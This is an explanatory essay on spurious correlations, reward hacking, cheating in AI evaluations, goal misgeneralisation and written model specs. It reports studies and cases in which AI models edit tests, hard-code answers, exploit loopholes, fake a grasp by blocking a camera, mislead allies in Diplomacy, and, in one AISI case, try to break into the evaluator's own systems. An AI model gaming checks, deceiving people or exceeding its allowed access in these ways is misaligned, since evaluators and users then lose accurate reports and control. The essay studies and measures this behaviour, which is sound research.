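So changing "tasty Mexican food" to "tasty Indian food" should leave the predicted sentiment unchanged.

Ordinary datasets rarely contain both versions of a review, so Veitch and colleagues worked out what pattern an invariant model's predictions would show in such data. They found that the pattern depends on what causes what. For example, suppose a model predicts a film's star rating from a review and should ignore the film's genre. The reviewer's opinion shapes the text, so the label is a cause of the input. Among films with the same rating, an invariant model's predictions must then have the same distribution for every genre.

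Suppose a model predicts whether readers will find a product review helpful, and should ignore whether the review is favourable. The review's text is a cause of the label. If a common cause links favourability and helpfulness, an invariant model's predictions must have the same distribution for favourable and unfavourable reviews overall.

The researchers tested this on Amazon reviews by penalising models that departed from the expected pattern. In the helpfulness task, favourable sentiment and helpfulness went together 30% of the time in training. On a test set where they went together 80% of the time, an ordinary model did worse than chance. Models with the right penalty did much better on that test set, but were somewhat less accurate on data like the training data. Using the wrong penalty for the causal structure could make a model more sensitive to irrelevant changes than using no penalty.

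Invariance can also mean discarding useful information. Veitch and colleagues point out that an enthusiastic reviewer may write a longer and more detailed review, which readers find more helpful. Because enthusiasm affects the amount of detail, a model that is invariant to sentiment has to ignore that detail, even if the detail predicts helpfulness in every setting.

Under this definition, the analyst chooses Z. Veitch and colleagues say that each analyst must judge whether a dependence is spurious for a particular use. For example, predicting a film's rating partly from its genre might be reasonable in one application but not in another.

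### Which changes count?

The main objection to the stability test is that no correlation survives every possible change. Even the rainfall rule would fail if somebody built a dam. To apply the test, someone has to decide which changes a model should withstand.

Arjovsky and colleagues allow a very broad range of changes, and even mention environments in which somebody has switched off the Sun. But they exclude any change to the average value of Y for given values of its direct causes, because no rule could keep predicting well if that average changed arbitrarily. They call the changes they allow *valid interventions*. The worst-case advantage of predicting only from direct causes therefore depends on allowing the gauge to break but not a dam to be built. An engineer who expects a dam next year and trusts the gauge would make the opposite choice and ignore the rainfall.

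Veitch and colleagues allow fewer changes. They hold the causal relationships and the overall frequency of each label fixed, and let only the common causes or the selection of examples vary. For example, a model might learn from films with at least 100 reviews and then have to rate all films. Sagawa and colleagues allow only changes in the proportions of groups that somebody has named. They warn that preparing for a very wide range of shifts can produce overly pessimistic models designed for unlikely conditions.

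The named groups don't have to be exactly right. Sagawa and colleagues trained networks to recognise blond hair in celebrity photographs, where very few of the blond people were men. With the correct groups, worst-group accuracy was 86.7%. When they replaced the gender label with one for lipstick and added four distracting attributes, such as glasses, accuracy on the original worst group was still 78.9%, compared with 37.8% for a network trained without groups.

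Another approach is to collect data from places or times that really differ, as Beery and colleagues did with camera traps. This avoids inventing implausible conditions, but the researchers still choose which differences to include. Beery and colleagues excluded some natural shifts to study another. They stayed within one region so that the species would be the same, and they trained and tested on alternate days because splitting the pictures at a single date would have brought in seasonal changes in plants and animals.

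A user could instead call a correlation a defect only if it fails under the conditions expected where the model will be used. A park that will keep the same ten cameras would then care about the 19.1% error rate, while a team planning to put cameras elsewhere would care about the 41.0% rate. This is the most practical choice, but it relies on a forecast that can be wrong. It also means that moving a camera can turn a correlation into a defect even though the model hasn't changed.

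### "Pizza" and "amazing"

A dispute about language data shows how much depends on the changes people have in mind. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, argue that in tasks that require understanding language, every correlation between a single word and the label is spurious. For example, "amazing" usually appears in favourable film reviews. But it can also appear in a sarcastic review or after "not", so a competent reader wouldn't judge a review by that word alone. In a proper test of understanding, they say, no word should reveal anything by itself. With two equally common labels, this means that

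P(positive | word) = 0.5, for every word

They also show how people's habits upset this balance. Suppose somebody builds a dataset by drawing examples from a perfectly balanced source. Whenever a negative example contains "amazing", the person rejects it with probability r and draws another. In the finished dataset,

P(positive | "amazing") = 1/(2 − r)

If r is 0, the word "amazing" doesn't help predict whether an example is positive. If r is ½, two-thirds of the examples with "amazing" are positive, and if r is 1, all of them are. Collecting more data in the same way only makes the correlation easier to detect. In a well-known collection of sentence pairs, Gardner and colleagues found detectable correlations even for ordinary words such as "for", "to" and "near".

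In *Informativeness and Invariance*, Jacob Eisenstein replied with a toy model of restaurant reviews in which reviewers tend to praise pizza and criticise sushi. Like "Titanic" in the film reviews, the word "pizza" predicts praise but doesn't affect the verdict. "Delicious" also predicts praise, but replacing it with "greasy" usually changes the verdict. Gardner and colleagues' definition treats the two words alike. Yet it is much easier to imagine reviewers who dislike pizza than reviewers who use "amazing" as a criticism. Eisenstein argues more generally that the frequency of words and phrases varies more between settings than their meanings do.

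A word can also matter without predicting anything by itself. Suppose a dataset contains equal numbers of these four sentences:

- The pizza was delicious. (positive)
- The pizza wasn't disgusting. (positive)
- The pizza wasn't delicious. (negative)
- The pizza was disgusting. (negative)

Each word appears equally often with each label, so the dataset meets Gardner and colleagues' standard. But changing "delicious" to "disgusting", or "was" to "wasn't", reverses the label. Real text almost never has this balance, so their definition counts nearly every word as spurious. Eisenstein recommends focusing on words like "pizza", which predict the label even though replacing them would not change it. Finding these words requires knowledge of the subject, and Eisenstein argues that no meaningful definition of spuriousness can avoid relying on such knowledge.

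The two sides disagree less than they first appear to. Gardner and colleagues accept that "amazing" is a useful clue for a system that only has to sort film reviews. They object to it when the aim is a system that understands how language expresses sentiment, because such a system would have to handle sarcasm and negation even if they are rare in the data. Eisenstein is more concerned with whether a model will still work for different reviewers.

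### Do the tests agree?

Even people who agree that backgrounds may change need to know which training method works best when they do, and the usual benchmarks rank the methods differently. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, examined published worst-group accuracies for many methods and found that the best method on Waterbirds was the second worst on NICO++, another image benchmark.

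Bell and colleagues suggest that a benchmark is useful only if standard training does badly on some of its groups and different methods get different scores. It should also rank methods in much the same way as similar benchmarks do. To measure similarity, they trained two versions of a model: a standard one, and a reweighted one that gives more weight to examples from small groups. They then compared the probability that each version gives to the correct labels in the worst group:

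K = log [P(correct labels, reweighted model) / P(correct labels, standard model)]

A high K means relying on the correlation harms the standard model a lot. K was 1.32 for Waterbirds and −0.47 for NICO++. NICO++ therefore seems to be difficult mainly for other reasons, which may be why the methods rank so differently on it. Another benchmark, ImageNetBG, met none of the three requirements.

They advise calculating K for one's own data and using the method that did best on the benchmark with the closest K. In five of eight trials, this did at least as well as both alternatives, averaging over all the benchmarks and averaging over only the valid ones. It never beat averaging over all of them by more than about two percentage points. Calculating K also requires labelled groups, so it can't reveal a correlation that nobody has thought of.

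A model's accuracy on familiar data may already indicate how well it will cope with change. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found that models with higher accuracy on familiar data usually had higher accuracy on shifted data too. The pattern held for many kinds of model and several natural shifts, including ones in satellite and wildlife photographs, but was weaker for some artificial distortions and a set of tissue images. If it were general, engineers could improve accuracy on familiar data and worry less about correlations that fail under new conditions.

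Salaudeen and colleagues attribute this pattern to the usual benchmarks, which leave out the harmful shifts. In separate work, they searched for groups of examples on which average accuracy hides a model's failures. According to MIT IMES's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, they trained thousands of models, looked for new examples that the models with the best ordinary accuracy often got wrong, and separated these from examples that were just difficult. A search for failures will tend to find some, but the examples in each group resembled one another in content, so they are unlikely to be random mistakes.

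Other recent results also suggest caution. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2025) found that wrong labels combined with irrelevant features can reverse the pattern, so that models with better ordinary accuracy do worse after a shift. *ODP-Bench* (2025) tested methods for predicting a model's accuracy on shifted data. The methods failed on datasets with strong spurious correlations between groups and labels, but worked reasonably well on groups without such correlations.

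This is consistent with what Miller and colleagues measured, because one model can do better than another on shifted data as a whole and worse on one part of it. Their results suggest that fragile correlations do limited harm on average in many recorded natural shifts. The harm can be greater than that average at a hospital whose patients mostly belong to the group where the model fails.

### Fragile but useful, stable but objectionable

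Using the stability test too strictly can make a model worse at its job. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) describes an experiment on two models that take both pictures and text. The researchers gave them extra training on pictures with misleading clues. As the share of these pictures grew, the models did better on new kinds of misleading picture but worse on ordinary ones. Somebody who expects mostly ordinary pictures might reasonably prefer the original models. Similarly, someone who uses a model only to sort their own film website's reviews has little reason to stop it relying on "amazing", provided they check now and then that the word still predicts praise.

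The test can also pass a correlation that people have good reason to reject. For example, a chest tube may predict a collapsed lung at every hospital, but untreated patients don't have the tube. The test detects this failure only if someone has already decided that those patients matter and should count as a separate group. It can't rule out a correlation that holds equally well for every group and in every place, such as one that reflects a long-standing injustice, where people object to the correlation's use rather than its accuracy.

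## When is a high-scoring strategy a cheat rather than a solution?

People can also accept a model's score but object to how the model earned it. This objection is common with models trained by reinforcement learning, which learn strategies for acting. *Reward hacking*, also called *specification gaming*, means scoring highly on a reward or test in a way its designers did not intend. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) applies the term even to the pneumonia network, because the network earned part of its score by recognising the hospital.

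### A racing boat and a Go move

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of AI systems that surprised their builders. In one, researchers trained an agent to maximise its points in CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game, assuming that a high score would mean finishing the race. But the game also gives points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and drove in circles to hit them repeatedly, catching fire and crashing into other boats. On average it scored 20% more than human players.

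In 2016, AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, played the champion Lee Sedol. It made its 37th move in the second game on the fifth line of the board, though players learn to make that kind of move only on the third or fourth. Some players thought the person placing the stones for AlphaGo had made a mistake, but the move helped AlphaGo win the game. Human players have since studied the program's unconventional ideas and become better at Go.

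Reinforcement learning helped to produce both strategies, nobody foresaw either, and neither broke the rules of its game. Dharna and colleagues define reward hacking as an effective but unintended way to obtain reward. Taken literally, their definition would include Move 37, since nobody at DeepMind intended it. "Unintended" therefore has to mean contrary to what the designers wanted, not just unforeseen.

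The two cases differ in how the score relates to the goal. AlphaGo was scored on winning, which is what its makers wanted, so a surprising way of winning was still a success. The boat was scored on points, which were a proxy for racing well, so a surprising way to collect them might not involve racing. The circling boat would have been a discovery if the researchers had wanted to know the highest score anyone could reach in CoastRunners.

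Experts' approval is a less reliable guide. In 2017 the poker program Libratus sometimes bet around $10,000 when there was only $100 or $200 to win. Top players had avoided such bets because they associated them with bad play, but they began using them after losing to Libratus. They had been wrong, and they changed their minds because the bets helped them win money, which was already their goal.

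Even in a game with a clear winner, people can disagree about what the goal was. Meta's program Cicero plays Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances and often betray them. Its makers designed it to send only messages that matched its plans. When it planned something that an ally would dislike, it often sent that ally no message, then later apologised for not having seen the ally's message in time. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped to develop Cicero, told Dharna and colleagues that this worked surprisingly well. Dharna and colleagues present Cicero as an example of superhuman play, which is reasonable if the goal was to win, but somebody who wanted an honest negotiator could call the same behaviour an exploit.

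### Two formal definitions

Mathematical definitions of reward hacking compare two reward functions, the one used in training and the one that expresses what people want. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, and J(π) is the average total reward that a policy π earns. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a pair of reward functions *hackable* if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

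J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

In other words, some change of policy raises one reward and lowers the other.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, compare the trained policy with a reference policy, such as the way people usually drive. They require the training reward to be correlated with the true reward in the situations that the reference policy meets, because otherwise nobody would have chosen it as a proxy. Reward hacking occurs when training on the proxy produces a policy that does worse than the reference by the true reward:

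J(trained policy, true reward) < J(reference policy, true reward)

A cleaning robot, adapted from an example by Skalse and colleagues, shows how the definitions can differ. Suppose the owner wants as many clean rooms as possible. The attic is the hardest room to clean, so the owner programs the robot to earn three points for the attic and one point for any other room. One battery charge is enough for any of these routines:

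| Routine | Points | Clean rooms |
|---|---|---|
| Kitchen only | 1 | 1 |
| Bedroom and kitchen | 2 | 2 |
| Attic only | 3 | 1 |

Switching from "bedroom and kitchen" to "attic only" raises the points and lowers the number of clean rooms, so this pair of rewards is hackable. A robot trained on points will end up cleaning only the attic. By Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, whether this is reward hacking depends on what the robot did before. If it used to clean the bedroom and kitchen, the owner now has one clean room fewer, so it is. If it used to clean only the kitchen, the owner is no worse off, so it isn't. (In both of the old routines the robot earns one point for each room it cleans, so the points do qualify as a proxy.)

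Skalse and colleagues proved that if a policy may leave some choices to chance, every pair of reward functions is hackable unless the two rank all policies the same way or one gives every policy the same reward. Suppose the owner values all three rooms equally but forgets the kitchen and gives one point each for the attic and bedroom. This proxy is safe if the robot follows a fixed routine, because any routine that earns more points cleans at least one more of the two rewarded rooms, which makes up for a dirty kitchen.

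But a robot that cleans only the attic every day averages 1 point and 1 clean room a day, while one that cleans the kitchen every day and the attic nine days in ten averages 0.9 points and 1.9 clean rooms. The proxy is therefore hackable after all. Almost any realistic proxy will be hackable in this sense, so we can't use the label to distinguish the points in CoastRunners from a proxy that works well in practice.

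Laidlaw and colleagues' definition is more selective. They tested it in five simulated environments, most of which other researchers had already used as examples of reward hacking. In one, a few self-driving cars shared the roads with human drivers. The proxy was the average speed of all vehicles, and the true reward was higher when total commuting time was shorter. The two were correlated under humanlike driving. Cars trained on speed alone learned to block the ramps onto the highway, so traffic on the highway moved freely while everybody on the ramps waited. The true reward fell from −2,280 to −57,380. In all five environments, training on the proxy alone gave a worse result than the reference policy.

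The definition also suggests penalising a policy for reaching situations that the reference policy rarely reaches. With the best settings, this penalty produced better results than the reference policy in all five environments. But it may also exclude good strategies that are unusual, such as AlphaGo's best-known move, which people rarely made. In a simulation of pandemic restrictions, the reference policy scored −12.26, the best policy with a penalty scored −10.24, and a policy trained directly on the true reward scored −2.65.

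### Where does the true reward come from?

Both definitions assume that somebody already knows the true reward. Skalse and colleagues point out that their definition is symmetric, so swapping the two reward functions doesn't change whether they are hackable. Suppose the robot's owner keeps paintings in the attic and cares about that room three times as much as any other. Then the points are the true reward, the number of clean rooms is the misleading measure, and cleaning the attic is the best routine, even though the robot behaves the same as before.

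In experiments, researchers choose what counts as the true reward. In their language-model test, Laidlaw and colleagues used two reward models, which are networks trained to predict which answers people prefer. They treated the larger one as the true reward and the smaller one as the proxy. In their other environments, they also trained a policy on the true reward for comparison. They didn't do this for the language model because they had found that, with enough training, a policy could hack the larger reward model too. To call that hacking, they must have been judging the policy by some standard other than the reward they had labelled "true".

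Another option is to let people judge the behaviour directly. Dharna and colleagues describe an experiment in which people watched pairs of short videos of a simulated robot hand and chose the video in which the hand came closer to grasping an object. The robot learned to block the camera's view of the object with its hand, which looked like a grasp on screen. The researchers fixed this by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge. The viewers wanted the robot to hold the object but could not see whether it did, so their approval was itself a proxy.

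### What evaluators count as cheating

Organisations that test AI models need an answer because they must decide which successes to count. Hamin and Edelman wrote a definition in 2025 for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Under their definition, a model cheats if it exploits a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the evaluators built it, "solving the task in a way that subverts the validity of the measurement". A companion page, NIST's *Background*, adds that the evaluator's intent determines whether a strategy is cheating. Whether the model understood that intent, or should have, is a separate question.

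*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, defines cheating as doing something outside the scope of the task, or something the rules forbid, to reach a goal by a shortcut. The definition includes unsuccessful attempts.

In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) count an action as specification gaming when it scores highly and the model's developers or users did not intend it.

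One real case counts as cheating under some of these definitions but not others. AISI once set up a cybersecurity task incorrectly, which made it impossible to solve. The model being tested kept trying, and ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own systems. The attempt failed but set off a security alert. AISI presents it as a particularly stark example of cheating. By Hamin and Edelman's definition it was not cheating, because the model never solved the task and so did not distort the measurement. By Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues' definition it was not specification gaming either, because the action earned no score. The definitions differ because Hamin and Edelman want to know whether a score is valid, while AISI also wants to know whether people can trust a model to stay within its limits.

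Whether a strategy is a cheat can also depend on whose intent counts. Some coding tests give a model an old version of a program and ask it to fix a bug. Hamin and Edelman found models that looked up a newer version in which the program's developers had already fixed the bug. They count this as cheating because the test is meant to measure skill at fixing bugs. But a programmer who only wanted a working program might be pleased, and might have done the same. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues' phrase "developers or users" leaves open whose intent matters when the two conflict.

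How an evaluator defines cheating can greatly change a model's measured ability. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. METR uses such tests to estimate a model's *time horizon*, the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. METR normally counts runs that exploit loopholes as failures, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. Counting those runs as successes raised the estimate to more than 270 hours, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*. METR considers neither number a reliable measure of the model's ability.

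### How often do models cheat?

CAISI used AI reviewers to search the records of its past evaluations for cheating (*Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale*, 2025). Several reviewers read each record, along with examples of known kinds of cheating and information about the intended solution. Cheating led to success in 0.1% to 0.3% of runs on two public benchmarks, depending on the benchmark and the kind of cheating, and in 4.8% of runs on an internal cybersecurity benchmark. These are minimum estimates because the reviewers may have missed cases.

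AISI's more recent figures are higher, partly because they include failed attempts. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, the rate of attempted cheating ranged from 7.8% of runs for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 (67 of 475 runs). When AISI asked the models about this behaviour afterwards, they described it as wrong less than half the time. AISI thinks some models may have misunderstood what the rules allowed.

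An obvious remedy is to ask the model to respect the designer's intent. METR tried this in June 2025, and Rogero reprints the results:

| Instruction added to the task | Runs with reward hacking |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the designer likely intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| Take no shortcuts, because the work will help Alzheimer's research | 70% |

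Rogero's table has no sample sizes, so the rise from 80% to 95% could be chance. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) also warn in *EvalSafetyGap* that METR's cases come from particular tasks and don't show how common the behaviour is in general. Still, none of the requests came close to stopping the behaviour. The results don't show whether the model misjudged the designer's intent or disregarded it.

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) identified cheating without having to interpret each run. They took programming tasks with a written description and automatic tests, then changed the tests to contradict the description. For example, if the correct answer to a counting problem was 2, a changed test might accept only 3. The researchers told the models to follow the description, so any program that passed the tests must have departed from it.

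OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the impossible tasks based on bugs in real software when the researchers changed one expected answer, and 54% when they instead added a test that contradicted an existing one. On short programming puzzles with one changed answer, it passed only 2.9%. Some models edited the tests despite being told not to, and others wrote code that treated the tested cases differently.

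The wording of the instructions sometimes made a large difference. The researchers gave GPT-5 and OpenAI's o3 the puzzles with contradictory tests and told them to follow the description without changing the tests. Both models passed more than 85%. When the researchers added that a model should stop and explain if it found a faulty test, and should not tailor its code to pass, GPT-5's rate fell to 1% and o3's to 33%. On the real software, similar wording reduced GPT-5's rate only from 66% to 54%. Giving the models a command for handing the task back to a person reduced GPT-5's rate to 9%, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

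The benchmark's definition of cheating assumes that the description takes priority over the tests. One of the looser prompts told the model both to follow the description and to pass all the tests, which was impossible. A model that passed had obeyed one instruction and broken the other, so it is less clear that it cheated. But the rates for GPT-5 and o3 were also above 85% with the prompt that didn't mention passing, so contradictory instructions can't fully explain them.

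Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested a wider range of behaviour in eight settings, five of which did not involve coding. In one, a customer service model had to give every customer a link for rating its performance, and the researchers measured whether it left out the link more often for angry customers. In another, one task's description was missing, and they checked whether the model invented an answer instead of reporting the problem. All the leading models they tested exploited most of the settings in at least some runs.

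They also compared four pairs of openly available models to find out whether *reasoning training* makes exploits more common. Reasoning training is reinforcement learning on problems such as mathematics and coding that teaches a model to work through a problem before answering. In every pair, the model with more of this training exploited its tasks more often, at a rate 32% to 170% higher than the other model's. On average, the rate rose by 301% in the coding settings and by 43% in the others.

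Part of the increase may reflect greater ability, because some earlier models couldn't get far enough in the more complicated tasks to exploit them. The researchers also can't tell how much came from exploits that earned rewards during training and how much from learning to reason in general. They acknowledge that some tasks may be ambiguous, but most had at least one model that rarely exploited them, so it was usually possible to work out what the task required.

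It is unclear whether more capable models cheat more. Zhong and colleagues found that they generally did, although newer Claude models cheated less than an older one. AISI found no clear trend in its tests and suggests that the details of training matter more than ability. Rogero cites another benchmark, SpecBench, on which more capable models cheated less.

### Does the fault lie in the reward?

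Some people reply that the fault lies with the reward, not the model. Dharna and colleagues take this view of NetHack, a game in which the player must bring an amulet back from the bottom of a dungeon. Agents almost never manage this, so researchers usually give them points for smaller achievements, such as killing monsters. In a 2021 competition, many high-scoring agents stayed near the top of the dungeon and kept killing monsters. Dharna and colleagues write that the agents did not know this was undesirable, and that the failure was in using points as a substitute for progress.

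The reply is convincing for agents like these. The boat's training rewarded it only for points, so it could not learn that people wanted it to race. Correcting the reward alone can also correct the behaviour. One researcher rewarded an agent in the game *Pokémon Red* for seeing new images on the screen, hoping that it would explore. It stayed in one place, where moving flowers and water kept producing new images. Once the researcher required a larger change before an image counted as new, the agent explored the rest of the map.

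*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) describes a method that automates this kind of repair. A person compares pairs of behaviours, and the method uses the comparisons to learn a correction to the designer's reward. The correction mostly reduces the reward for behaviour that the original overvalued. On several standard examples of reward hacking, the method needed far fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch. A statistical model supplied the comparisons in these experiments, but in practice somebody would have to recognise that a behaviour was bad, so the method still depends on a human judgement about what the task was for.

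Language models differ from the boat because people also give them instructions in words. Gomez (2026), in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, tested whether such instructions could prevent cheating when the tests were faulty. Eight models attempted nine programming problems whose tests rejected some correct solutions or contained errors. Gomez counted a run as reward hacking if the model submitted a prepared answer instead of computing one, or edited the tests, even if its solution turned out to be correct. There were 360 runs in each condition:

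| What Gomez added | Runs with reward hacking |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.6% |
| A brief instruction in the prompt | 16.9% |
| A tool for reporting problems | 15.0% |
| A written policy against hacking | 9.7% |
| The policy and the reporting tool | 5.3% |

On nine other problems with sound tests, reward hacking was close to zero, which supports the view that faulty tests are to blame. But the faulty tests stayed the same in all five conditions of the table, and the rate still fell by more than three-quarters. Six of the eight models stopped hacking completely when they had both the policy and the tool. The models also solved about as many problems as before, so they weren't simply giving up. Before the main experiment, Gomez had excluded six other models because they hacked too rarely, in under 8% of runs with the same kind of faulty tests. A faulty test therefore creates an opportunity to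 cheat, but whether a model takes it also depends on the model and its instructions. (With only nine faulty problems, Gomez regards the evidence that this would hold for other problems as suggestive.)

Someone could still argue that an earlier, faulty reward taught the model to cheat. The increases after reasoning training fit this explanation. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues cite a statement by Anthropic that Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes wrote code to suit particular tests at least partly because its training had rewarded this. But, as with the pneumonia network, knowing where a habit came from doesn't settle whether it is a defect.

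The two explanations require different repairs. If the tests are faulty, engineers should correct them, and Gomez's reporting tool helped find the faults. If a model cheats whenever it meets a faulty test, correcting one test won't stop it from cheating on the next faulty one. Instructions can reduce the cheating, but the most effective ones in these experiments named the forbidden actions. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues expect such instructions to work less well outside experiments, where developers don't know every possible exploit in advance.

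## Can designers state their intent clearly enough to decide?

Developers never write down everything they want from a model. Their intent may be a wish they had before training, a rule they wrote, or a reaction to what the model did. These can conflict, so if we use intent to decide which learned correlations are defects, it matters which one we choose.

### Bugs in ordinary software

People often disagree about which problems are bugs, even in ordinary software, where intent should be clearest because programmers write the behaviour themselves and a bug is a departure from a specification. Herzig, Just and Zeller (2013), in *It's Not a Bug, It's a Feature*, rechecked 7,401 resolved reports from five open-source Java projects. They counted a report as a bug only if resolving it meant correcting what the code did. By this rule, 33.8% of the reports filed as bugs were something else, such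 as a request for an improvement or a mistake in the documentation.

Herzig and colleagues suspect that users and developers see the same program differently. Users tend to report a bug whenever software doesn't do what they expected, and developers rarely correct the label afterwards. The researchers' own rules for classifying reports are also disputable. For example, one rule counts making an existing feature match its specification as an improvement, although many engineers would call that fixing a bug. The researchers accept that other rules would have given different figures.

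When a program and its documentation conflict, either one may be wrong, and people have to decide which. For example, somebody reported that the web server Tomcat ignored a certain setting, and the developers resolved the report by correcting the setting's spelling in the documentation.

### Which goal did the agent learn?

Designers can reward exactly what they want and still get a model that pursues something else. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2021) trained agents to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs past enemies and obstacles. The agents were rewarded only for reaching a coin, which in training was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent generally ran past it to the end, still dodging obstacles skilfully. They call this *goal misgeneralisation*, meaning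 that under new conditions an agent keeps its abilities but pursues something other than what its training rewarded.

Unlike the faulty reward that gave the circling boat in CoastRunners a high score, the CoinRun agent's reward was correct, and the agent scored badly on it. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) explains how training can miss this problem. It calls a level *non-distinguishing* if every strategy that is best for the substitute goal is also best for the true goal. If all the training levels are like this, an agent that has mastered "go right" already earns the most reward it can, so training does not correct its goal.

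An agent's success rate can hide the problem, because many coins happen to lie in its path. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a trained agent collected the coin in 59.13% of levels with random coin positions. A baseline agent did so in 55.50%, and the small difference may reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

Varying the coin's position in training helps. Langosco and colleagues saw a large improvement when just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Rohin Shah and colleagues spread the coins over the last 20% of each level, and the agent learned to find them anywhere. But designers must first notice that their training levels are ambiguous.

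Sometimes designers have no preference until the ambiguity appears. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Whether this is a mistake depends on whether the designers wanted the agent to follow colour or shape, which the reward had never distinguished. The researchers call it goal misgeneralisation only on the assumption that the designers wanted lines.

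It can also be hard to say which goal an agent has learned. In CoinRun, "go right" and "go to the end wall" produced the same behaviour until the researchers made the wall permeable. The agent then ran through the wall all 114 times it got there. Yet the part of the network that estimates future reward gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, so it had learned a different substitute for the coin than the part that chooses actions.

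### Written codes of behaviour

Companies that make language models try to reduce such ambiguity by writing down how a model should behave. OpenAI calls its document the Model Spec, and Anthropic calls the one for its Claude models a constitution.

The Model Spec ranks instructions by authority. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), nothing in a conversation can override the "root" rules. System, developer and user instructions follow in that order, and guidelines come last. This ranking determines which instruction a model should follow when a developer and a user disagree, though the user may still feel that the model has failed.

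*Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that benefiting humanity is OpenAI's own goal, and that the company doesn't want its models to pursue it autonomously. Models should follow the ranked instructions even when some people disagree with the result. If it is unclear how a rule applies, the Model Spec's preamble should help resolve the question. The overview in the October 2025 version of the *Model Spec* (2025) listed several aims, including preventing serious harm to people and protecting OpenAI from legal and reputational harm. These aims could favour different readings of an unclear rule.

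OpenAI also revises the document often. The August 2026 version clarified how a model should handle false premises, and Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists an October update with clearer guidance on human intent and oversight. The same reply could therefore comply with one version and violate the next.

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) searched for cases where model specs give no clear answer. They drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models express in conversation, and used language models to write requests that set the two values in each pair against each other. In one request, a user asks for a paragraph, without caveats, assuring the company's board that moving to the cloud will definitely halve its IT costs.

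Twelve models from four companies answered the requests. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 6 for how strongly it favoured each of the two values. The researchers measured disagreement by the standard deviation of the twelve scores, using the value that divided the models more. They set the threshold for high disagreement at 1.5, which is the standard deviation when half the models score 0 and the other half score 3. More than 70,000 of the roughly 300,000 scenarios showed substantial disagreement across most of the models.

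To find out whether disagreement pointed to faults in a code, the researchers compared answers from five OpenAI models with the Model Spec. Three models from different companies acted as judges, and an answer failed if most of them called it non-compliant or ambiguous. Each row of the table covers 1,000 scenarios:

| Scenarios | All five models passed | All five models failed |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 76.1% | 1.1% |
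| High disagreement among all twelve models | 39.3% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among OpenAI's models | 17.9% | 5.1% |

When five models give different answers and all of them fail, the specification they are judged against may be at fault. In some of these cases, refusing broke a rule about assuming good intentions, while answering broke a safety rule. In other cases, the Model Spec left too much open. For example, when a user asked how to build weapons for self-defence, every model refused and the judges passed them all, though only some suggested safer ways to protect oneself.

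Any two of the three judges gave the same verdict on only 68% to 77% of answers. Agreement among all three was 0.42, on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. They disagreed, for example, about an answer that left evolution and climate change out of a home-school science course at a parent's request. OpenAI's o3 passed the answer because it contained nothing false, while Claude 4 Sonnet failed it because leaving out established theories made it less accurate.

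These figures don't show how often codes fail in ordinary use, since the researchers chose requests that force a conflict. All five models could also fail to follow a perfectly clear rule because none had learned it. And the judges were language models, not the people who wrote the Model Spec. Those people could settle the dispute about the science course, but only by making a new decision, because the text supports both readings.

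### OpenAI's goblins

In 2025, OpenAI's models developed a habit of mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors, which nobody had thought to write a rule about. Use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, according to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), and the creatures became more common in later versions.

OpenAI traced the habit to Nerdy, a personality that ChatGPT users could select. OpenAI had instructed Nerdy to use playful language and had trained models with a reward for this style. In 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI checked, the reward tended to be higher for answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" than for other answers to the same problem. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", or about 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

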